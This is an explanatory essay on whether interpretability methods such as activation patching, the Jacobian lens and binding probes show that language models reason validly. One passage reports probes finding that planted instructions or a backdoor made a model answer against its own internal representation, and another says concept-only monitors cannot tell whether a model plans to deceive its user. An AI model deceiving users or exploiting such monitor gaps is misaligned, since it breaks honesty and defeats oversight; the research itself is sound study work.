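$$P(\text{Austin}) \approx w_{\text{hop}}\, P(\text{Texas} \mid \text{Dallas})\, P(\text{Austin} \mid \text{Texas}) + w_{\text{direct}}\, P_{\text{direct}}(\text{Austin})$$

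where the two weights $w$ are the probabilities of taking each route.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and each route leads to "Austin" with certainty. Swapping "Texas" for "California" on the first route then moves 30% of the probability from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is a substantial effect, but the other 70% never depended on "Texas". The effect shows that the route through "Texas" exists, but it doesn't show that this route produced the model's answer in the unaltered run.

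Tracing each link separately does not solve the problem either, because each step can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder.

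The last event in a causal chain does depend on the first if every route between them passes through the middle event, and the first event can set the middle one to any of its possible values. Mueller expects most chains of small components in neural networks to fail these conditions, because there are usually many routes around any one component. Evidence that "Dallas" affects "Texas" and that "Texas" affects "Austin" therefore doesn't establish that "Dallas" affects "Austin" through "Texas", which has to be tested separately.

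#### The transition responds to its support

The transition must depend on whatever makes the step valid, so that it no longer occurs when that support is removed. Suppose a system has the premises "it rained" and "rain wets this street", and concludes "this street is wet". The conclusion is true whenever both premises are true. But the system reaches it from "it rained" alone, because rain and wet streets often appeared together in its training.

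Now suppose the system is told that a new roof keeps rain off the street. The second premise no longer holds, but the system still concludes that the street is wet. Patching the "it rained" state would change the conclusion both before and after the roof was built. A system that used both premises would stop drawing the conclusion, unless it had another reason to.

Gottlieb and colleagues use a similar test to separate association from inference. They classify a transition as associative if conditioning can change it but reasons can't. In an example they quote, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, will feel sick at its smell even after learning that the real cause was poison on the fish. They also point out that association can link full statements, so a system may bind its concepts correctly and still fail this test.

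### A valid process with a weak patching effect

Conversely, a valid inference can produce little or no patching effect. Suppose System A has two copies of its "wet" state, and either one is enough to switch on "slippery". Switching off one copy then leaves "slippery" on, and only switching off both reveals that the conclusion depends on wetness.

Mueller compares this situation to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so an experimenter who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

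It is unclear how often language models contain redundancy this complete. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. More often, several components each contribute to an answer, so removing any one of them still has a measurable effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for the backup components that seem to compensate for an ablation. They studied how four language models judged statements true or false. A few neurons carried much of the signal for the verdict, and the researchers varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (unaltered) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ followed a nearly straight line:

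$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the signal. A counterweight is a component with a negative $\gamma_r$, which opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had chosen components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other components.

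For example, suppose a signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer and a counterweight subtracts 1 in response. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. No other component has become active to compensate for the loss, although the smaller drop makes it look that way.

Because of these effects, a small patching score is poor evidence that a step played no part. But *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) notes that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation can often still identify the important ones. Mueller recommends denoising as well as noising. In System A without rain, switching on either copy of "wet" would produce the conclusion "slippery" and reveal that copy's role.

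### Could better interventions close the gap?

A researcher might reply that these examples only show the need for better experiments. The reply is partly right, because each requirement suggests a test:

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Right content | Show the system streets that are dark but dry, or pale but wet, and see which ones activate the "wet" state. |
| Concepts form statements | Swap the roles of Rome and Milan in the prompt, and check that the internal states and the answer change to match. |
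| Truth preserved beyond the tested cases | Look for cases where the premises are true but the system's conclusion is false, such as an icy street. |
| Conclusion goes through the intermediate step | Block the direct route and see if the answer survives, then block the route through the intermediate step and compare. |
| Transition responds to its support | Remove one premise, for example by adding the roof, and see if the conclusion disappears. |

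The choice of test matters more than the number of repetitions. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and a person needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, flipping the "wet" state a thousand more times would not distinguish System A from System B, but testing them on a single icy street would. System B would conclude that it had rained, while System A would draw no conclusion because it has no information about rain.

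Four of these tests can give good evidence that a system meets the requirement, with the usual experimental uncertainty. The test for truth preservation can show that an inference is invalid, as a single icy street does for System B, but it cannot prove that an inference is valid, however many selected cases succeed.

An exception is a system with few enough cases to check them all, such as a calculator that adds only single digits. Knowing the mechanism can also help. If we open a larger calculator and find a circuit that adds each column and carries correctly, we have better reason to trust its answer to an untested sum than if we had only seen it get many sums right. Interventions that uncover such a mechanism are therefore stronger evidence than the same number of correct answers.

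All these tests also need a standard from outside the experiment, because without one they measure only influence. When the roof goes up and System A's conclusion changes, the change counts in System A's favour only because someone has already worked out that the conclusion no longer follows.

A mathematical proof can cover a set of cases too large to test one by one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched image-recognition networks for circuits, which are small sets of components that reproduce a network's output. One method tested each candidate circuit on sampled images, while the other used software to prove that the circuit's output stayed close to the full network's for every possible small change to those images.

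Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling method, depending on the dataset, stayed close throughout the region. All the circuits from the proof method did, by construction. On one standard set of photographs, the proofs raised the average time from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. Ladner and Althoff apply similar tools to parts of language models, but these tools can't yet handle a whole model.

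A proof of this kind shows that a circuit matches the network, but the circuit may still reason invalidly. A circuit taken from System B would match it perfectly and still infer rain from ice. If a circuit were simple enough to write out as a rule, a logician could check by hand whether the rule is valid. The result would also apply to the network for inputs the proof covers, as long as any remaining differences between the circuit and the network were too small to change the network's conclusion.

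## Swapping an intermediate step inside a model

Researchers can replace one intermediate step in a model's reasoning with another and see whether the answer changes to match, though they can't yet write out a production model's reasoning as a rule for a logician to check. Anthropic published such a test on the Dallas question in March 2025.

Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku and grouped related features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that bypassed Texas. They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote capital names, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features that promote capital names and left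 "Texas" largely unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues found the model's "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, but places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly. They present the result as proof that such a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

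### Reading and replacing a concept with the J-lens

The Dallas experiment needed a replacement model with 30 million features and a separate graph for each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a method that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), and uses it on many more questions.

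A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would alter the final layer's state at that position or a later one, $t'$. They average the results over positions and over 1,000 ordinary text prompts:

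$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a state's general tendency to make the model say certain words with effects peculiar to that prompt. Averaging mainly keeps the general tendency. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual final steps, including the matrix $W_U$ that turns a state into token scores:

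$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The J-lens gives a ranked list of words that a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of states that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25.

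*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" tops the lens's list at layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the list shifts towards body parts such as "legs" and "claws". The older logit lens, which leaves out $J_\ell$, shows "spider" only after layer 26.

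A reading shows only that the information is there. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts. They put the J-lens vectors for the source and target words side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ and compute how much of each the state contains, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two amounts:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

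The function $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two numbers. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then $c$ is (5, 1) and $\sigma(c) - c$ is (−4, 4). The swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant", leaving 1 and 5. The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" at every token position, it answers 6.

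### Why the particular new answer matters

Any change from 8 would have been enough for the causal claim. A change to 6 says more, because fewer explanations predict it. Imagine two hypotheses about the swap. On the first, the model looks up the leg count of whichever animal the state names. On the second, the swap merely damages the computation. Suppose they predict the following answers:

| Answer after the swap | Lookup | Damage |
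|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 10% |
| Another wrong number | 20% | 80% |
| Still 8 | 10% | 10% |

The answer has a 90% chance of changing under either hypothesis, so a change alone favours neither. But an answer of 6 is seven times as likely under lookup as under damage.

Experiments that compare a full swap with deletion alone support this reasoning. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports tests of five models on pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts that ask for the same relation but need different concepts. Swapping in the second prompt's concept promoted that prompt's answer in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials. Deleting the original concept without adding another suppressed the original answer but promoted the second prompt's answer in only 3.7% to 5.4% of trials. Random directions of matching size rarely produced a clean swap.

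Gurnee and colleagues tested their own swaps on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true intermediate step with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that follows from the replacement became the model's first choice. The success rate was 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A specific prediction is a weaker test when there are few possible answers. In another test, the model was given a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging them flipped the model's choice in both directions, but with only two options, any change would have matched the prediction.

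### Could the swap smuggle in the answer?

If the model gives the predicted answer after the swap, that does not rule out every explanation other than inference. The vector for "ant" might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer along with the animal.

To check whether swapping the intermediate step also inserts the new answer, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answer itself at different depths. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

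Neel Nanda, who wrote the patching guide with Heimersheim, reviewed an advance draft and considered a related alternative. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them, without inferring Paris from France. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country works better than swapping the city in the middle layers.

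Nanda's own replication was less clear on this point. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from just 25 prompts. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer had a stronger one throughout. He suspects that the questions the model could answer were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris. The results on multilingual prompts and typos replicated, but those on arithmetic and planned rhymes did not, which he attributes to possible experimenter error or a weaker model. He considers the paper's core claims replicated, although the parallel explanation has not been ruled out for two-hop questions in Qwen.

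The method may also work less well in small models. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool for trying the method on open models, includes a warning that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot, so users had to select fewer layers to get the desired result. Choosing layers this way is reasonable for a demonstration, but it weakens the evidence, because a result of "6" shows much less if a researcher adjusted the layers until "6" appeared.

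### Which part of the state carries the step

The vectors used in these swaps come from the J-lens, so a successful swap might not show that the model's own representation of the concept works the same way. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this with 90 two-hop prompts and a representation they derived without the lens. For a concept such as China, they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts.

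They split each of these representations into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but it had most of the effect:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 28% |
| Part outside, with re-entry blocked | 6% |

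In the last row, they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so later layers could not rebuild the new concept there. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the outside part worked mostly through the J-space.

The result is some evidence that the states have the right content, because a state that tracks China across different clues is less likely to be a reaction to one word in the prompt. It also suggests that the conclusion goes through the intermediate step, since blocking one place where the model holds that step removed most of the remaining effect.

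### An argument with several steps

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because the researcher can calculate what each replacement implies. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the J-lens readings, 21 reaches the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Activation patching without the J-lens gave the same order. For each number, Gurnee and colleagues took the average state over prompts in which that step had some other value, subtracted the average for the true value, and added the difference at a single layer. Changing 21 flipped the answer at around 71% depth but had no effect earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at around 79%, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement persuasive because it rules out many ways the lens readings could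 be spurious.

J-lens swaps on Sonnet 4.5 then tested what the model does with each number:

| Swap | What should follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 becomes another number | A different final sum | The new sum gains probability, but 49 stays on top |
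| 4 or 17 becomes another number | A different first sum | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are hard to explain by association. Both insert 63, so if "63" pulled the model towards a particular answer, the answers should match. They differ, and in each case the model applies the operations that remain at that point. The third row bears on the requirement that a transition respond to its support. When the operation changes but the number 21 stays in place, the conclusion changes too.

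The last row shows failed swaps, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. The swaps are therefore evidence for the steps from 21 to 42 and from 42 to the answer, but they don't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21.

### One concept, several questions

If a model reasons from a general "France" state, replacing that state with "China" should give the right results whatever the question. In one set of prompts, this replacement changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. A vector that only promoted "Beijing" would not have produced the right language or continent.

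The larger test used four kinds of concept: countries, months, animals and number words. Each kind had four questions and four items, which makes 12 possible swaps per question and 192 in total. The predicted answer came first in 76 swaps, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The other 34 successes were among the 96 month and animal swaps. Swaps tended to fail when the J-lens vector for the original concept was only weakly present before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that number-word swaps failed because the model either computes with small integers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't align with the vectors for number tokens.

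The arithmetic swaps show that replacing a number can work. It worked for 21 and 42 but not for 4 or 17. The J-lens may capture numbers better when a model has computed them than when it has read them, but these tests were not designed to compare the two.

A concept can pass the reuse test and still play no part in some tasks that need the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish without naming the language, then swapped its internal "Spanish" state for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The pattern held across eight passages, so the model uses the "Spanish" state to answer questions about the language but not to write in it.

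### How far the swaps support the inferential claim

There is a good case from this evidence for the view that these models infer. The swaps resemble the example of a model that places Dallas in Oklahoma and validly concludes "Oklahoma City". The prompt describes a spider, the researcher inserts "ant", and the model gives the answer that would be right if the animal were an ant. The inserted step appears in neither the prompt nor the original answer. Memorising "49" would not by itself explain why the model produces 133 when 63 replaces 21. On this view, the best explanation is that the model applies a general procedure to whatever content the state holds.

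That argument is strong for the transitions after the swap, but the swap doesn't test the earlier ones. If a model gets from "spins webs" to "spider" using only the fact that spiders spin webs, it affirms the consequent, like the system that inferred rain from a slippery street. The conclusion could be false, because some caterpillars spin webs too. The step would be valid if the model also used the premise that only spiders spin webs, or interpreted the prompt as being about the one animal that does. Replacing "spider" with "ant" can't show whether the step was valid, because the researcher intervenes after the model has taken it. A researcher could test the first transition by changing the clue and measuring the effect on the "spider" state.

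The swaps also don't show that the model combines its concepts into statements. A list containing "spider" and "legs" does not specify how the model relates them. The arithmetic results come closest to showing that the model combines concepts, because the effect of 63 depended on which number it replaced, but that could reflect the order of processing rather than any explicit structure.

For factual questions, the support requirement also remains largely untested. The fact that ants have six legs is presumably stored in the model's weights, and none of these swaps removes it. An experimenter could edit that fact and check whether inserting "ant" still leads to 6.

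A broader ablation provides evidence that the model needs the J-space. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero, while performance on simple classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. This makes it unlikely that the model answers most of those two-hop questions entirely outside the J-space. However, the ablation removes many concepts at once, so it does not show that a particular answer depended on its own intermediate step.

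Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model computes with and finding the algorithm that computes them. He considers the J-lens clearly a tool for finding variables, though swaps allow some inferences about the algorithm. Truth preservation is a property of the algorithm, so successful swaps on selected cases can't establish it.

### What the failed swaps leave open

Some failures occur because the J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can represent "Tchaikovsky" only through fragments of the name. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for longer names from the model's average state just before it would output them. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports that, in models that also process images, interventions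 generally had stronger effects when they used a larger set of word directions for each concept instead of its name alone.

All 50 intermediate steps in the two-hop test were single tokens, however, so long names cannot explain the 30% of swaps that failed on Sonnet and Opus. A single-token vector may still capture only part of the model's representation of the concept. The model may also have reached its original answer by a parallel route that the swap did not affect. Or the swap may have worked as intended, and the model may then have drawn the wrong conclusion from the new premise.

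Only the last of these would count against the validity of the step, and the model's answer helps tell them apart. If the model still answers 8 after the swap, the likely causes are an incomplete replacement or another route. If it answers 4, it may have used "ant" but made a bad inference from it, though damage could have the same effect. In the reuse test, failed swaps typically left the original answer ranked first, often with the predicted one lower down. Most of those failures therefore show the limits of the researchers' control over the model and provide little evidence about whether its inferences are valid.

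## What a list of active concepts leaves out

A J-lens reading is a ranked list of words, and a swap replaces one of those words with another. Whether an argument is valid depends on how its concepts combine into statements, which a list of words doesn't show. Compare these two arguments:

> All cats are mammals. All mammals are animals. Therefore, all cats are animals.

> All cats are animals. All mammals are animals. Therefore, all cats are mammals.

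The argument for "all cats are animals" is valid, but the argument for "all cats are mammals" is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. Replacing "cats" with "sparrows" gives a counterexample, because all sparrows and all mammals are animals, but sparrows aren't mammals.

A model working through either argument could have the same three active concepts: "cats", "mammals" and "animals". The same list fits many other arguments. Three concepts give six statements of the form "all X are Y". These statements give 60 arguments with two different premises and a conclusion that repeats neither, and only six of those arguments are valid.

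The binding problem is the question of how a system combines separate concepts into a statement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the J-lens leaves this question open. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well organise its concepts in ways their method misses, so an unstructured list is not evidence that the model's own states are unstructured.

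### A set of representations or a stream

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects invited replies to the J-lens paper from outside researchers. One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They distinguish a privileged set of representations, which a model can report and use flexibly, from a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms also unify those representations, for example by letting the current contents influence what enters next. A stream could support reasoning, in which "later representations should follow logically from earlier ones".

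Butlin and colleagues find strong support for a privileged set but are not fully convinced that there is a stream. They count the spider swap and the arithmetic readings as evidence for a stream, because earlier contents shaped later ones, but note that these results don't show that the contents as a whole influence what comes next. They would also like an account of how information enters the J-space, and evidence of attention heads that copy its contents more completely and accurately than the known ones do.

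That evidence could show that a unified stream exists without showing that its contents follow logically, because such a stream could carry "cats", "animals" and "mammals" through the invalid argument as well as the valid one. Butlin and colleagues suggest one form the missing structure might take, in which a model represents "dog-as-agent" (the dog bites) separately from "dog-as-patient" (someone bites the dog). The J-lens has a vector for the token "dog" but none for either role.

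### Logging statements instead of concepts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify a system's propositional attitudes as well as its concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is raining". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

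The attitude matters for arguments too. Someone may suppose that it is raining and work out that the match would then be cancelled. They can conclude "if it is raining, the match will be cancelled", but not that the match will be cancelled.

The philosopher Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a separate program would record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess player, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extension, reason logging, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it.

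Such a log would give a logician premises and conclusions to check. But its causal links would show only which attitudes contributed to a conclusion, not whether they supported it. The log might also miss some premises. Chalmers places inactive beliefs in a network's weights, so a log of active states alone could omit the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas.

No current method comes close to full thought logging. Chalmers assesses four kinds:

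| Method | What it can provide | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The location of a fact the researcher has chosen | A way to find facts nobody thought to look for |
| Probes | Whether a chosen statement holds, such as "there is a black piece on this square" | A way to train without known answers, or to detect goals |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split a state into many features | An open-ended list of active features | A way to combine concepts into statements |
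| Chain of thought | Complete sentences | Assurance that they match the internal process and leave nothing important out |

Even editing a fact inside a model may not give the model a complete statement. Chalmers describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". This would be surprising if the edit had given the model a general premise about the tower's location, but not if it had only linked one name to another.

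### How models pair names with facts

Experiments on simpler statements show that models do keep track of which concepts belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". A list of the people and countries would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France, so the model needs some record of the pairs.

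Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a matching tag, which they call a binding ID, to the states for each pair:

$$\begin{aligned} Z_{\text{Alice}} &= f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), & Z_{\text{France}} &= f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) \\ Z_{\text{Bob}} &= f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), & Z_{\text{Thailand}} &= f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) \end{aligned}$$

In each state $Z$, the vector $f$ carries the concept and $b$ carries the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. The researchers estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over many texts. They then exchanged the tags and left the concepts alone. The table gives the model's accuracy according to the original text:

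| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two cities, so guessing would give 50%. Accuracy near zero means the model almost always chose the other person's city, which damage alone would not explain. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs and the correct answers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

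This is good evidence that the pairing affects the answer. When the pairs changed but the concepts stayed the same, the model's conclusion changed to match, even though the model also had to work out each country's capital.

Later work suggests that models use more than a simple tag. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of the state encodes the order in which a text mentions things, and changing this part changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models and found that they rely on position mainly for items near the start or end of a text. Position is unreliable for items in the middle, where two other mechanisms help the models retrieve the right one.

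The model may not store the full set of pairs in any one place, either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 70B as it read about objects in several boxes. The state at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A researcher who looks for premises only at the final token could therefore miss some that the model can still retrieve from earlier positions.

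*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses binding to decode whole statements. Its probes first pick out names, countries, occupations and foods from the states at individual tokens. They then pair each attribute with a name by measuring how well the binding parts of their states match, giving results such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When planted instructions, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer unfaithfully, the decoded statements stayed closer to the text than the answers did. A model can apparently represent the right premises and still give an answer that conflicts with them.

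These probes could not distinguish between the cats arguments. They cover three relations and infer the relation from the type of attribute, so a country is always taken to mean "lives in". Their matching measure is also symmetric, giving "cats" and "mammals" the same score in either order. It could show that the two concepts belong together but not which class contains the other. Feng and colleagues leave assigning roles to future work.

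### Who did what to whom

Roles matter for safety because a model that plans to deceive its user is a different danger from a user who plans to deceive the model. A monitor that detected only the concepts involved would respond to both in the same way. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) use this example to motivate a direct test of whether the J-space encodes roles.

They gave three open models sentences in which two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, appeared in either role. The sentences varied in construction and word order, so the person who acted did not always come first. A linear probe then tried to read the roles from the model's state at the end of the sentence:

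| Part of the state | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98–99% |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 95–98% |
| Random part of matching size | 59–64% |
| J-space part | 57–59% |

Guessing would give 50%. The residual stream contains information about roles, but very little of it is in the part that the J-lens reads.

The high scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pair of people. When the researchers tested a probe on a pair it was not trained on, accuracy at the same position fell below chance for every part of the state. They attribute this to the probe's set-up, but it means the 98% is not evidence of an "agent" pattern that works for any pair. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, also found that the similarity between a model's representations of two sentences reflected their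 syntax rather than whether their roles matched, although some attention heads did capture roles robustly.

Dawlah and colleagues' interventions are harder to interpret. Pushing states along a direction meant to encode a person's role changed the model's role assignments no more than pushing them along control directions did. The edits may have been too weak, because a test swap of one person for another had almost no effect in any of the three models.

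Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at a person's position had a clearer effect in one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Its accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy in matching people to professional cues stayed at 92%. Removing a random part of the same size had little effect. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding. So the J-space seems to contribute to binding, at least in that Gemma model, even though a probe can barely recover the roles from it.

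### Turning activations into sentences

A sentence has to assign roles, so translating a state into sentences might work better than translating it into a list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method for translating states into sentences. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

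The model writing the description may invent the structure. If an activation contained only "Alice", "Bob", "lent" and "book", a model writing fluent sentences would still have to make someone the lender. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both models are first trained on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. We should therefore expect well-formed sentences in the description, whether or not the activation itself contains well-formed statements.

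Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of these methods' output is made up in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. For all four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, over 75% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives three other names.

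The descriptions still contain a lot of real information. A language model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But training rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation, including false details.

Lek and colleagues also checked whether descriptions capture more than a text's topic. They compared closely related texts that differ in the answer to a question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A second language model answered the question using a description of either the right text or the other one. Early in training, the correct answer became about 3 to 11 times as probable with the right description as with the other (geometric average). This score combines many kinds of difference, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions get roles right, such as who lent the book. A new training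 method reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, but only to between 61% and 73%.

These figures compare the descriptions with the source text, not with what the model represents. If a model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma, an accurate description of its state would include that mistake, and the claim would be counted as an invention. Fewer than 75% of the claims could therefore misdescribe the model's states, but researchers would need interventions to identify which claims do.

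### A test of binding

A researcher can test binding without decoding any sentences. The test is to exchange the roles, keep the concepts fixed, and see whether the conclusion changes as logic requires. Invented words work better than "cats" and "mammals", because a model already knows that cats are mammals and might accept the invalid argument for that reason. With daxes, wugs and blicks, there are four cases:

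| First premise | Second premise | What follows about daxes and blicks |
|---|---|---|
| All daxes are wugs | All wugs are blicks | All daxes are blicks |
| All wugs are daxes | All wugs are blicks | Neither class must contain the other |
| All daxes are wugs | All blicks are wugs | Neither class must contain the other |
| All wugs are daxes | All blicks are wugs | All blicks are daxes |

Swapping the roles in one premise should remove the conclusion, and swapping them in both should reverse it. A system with only a list of concepts would give the same answer whether neither, one or both premises were swapped. A damaged system might lose the original conclusion but would be unlikely to reach the reversed one reliably.

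The exchange has to happen inside the model, because rewriting the prompt would show only that the answer depends on the wording. Dawlah and colleagues suggest copying in the state from a sentence with the opposite roles, which here would mean patching the state from "All wugs are daxes" into a run on "All daxes are wugs". The researcher should also check that the model can still name all three classes afterwards.

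Those two sentences also mention the classes in opposite orders, so word order could produce a misleading result. "Only wugs are daxes" controls for this. It mentions wugs first but means the same as "All daxes are wugs", so copying in its state should leave the conclusion unchanged.

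## Right answers reached by shortcuts and parallel routes

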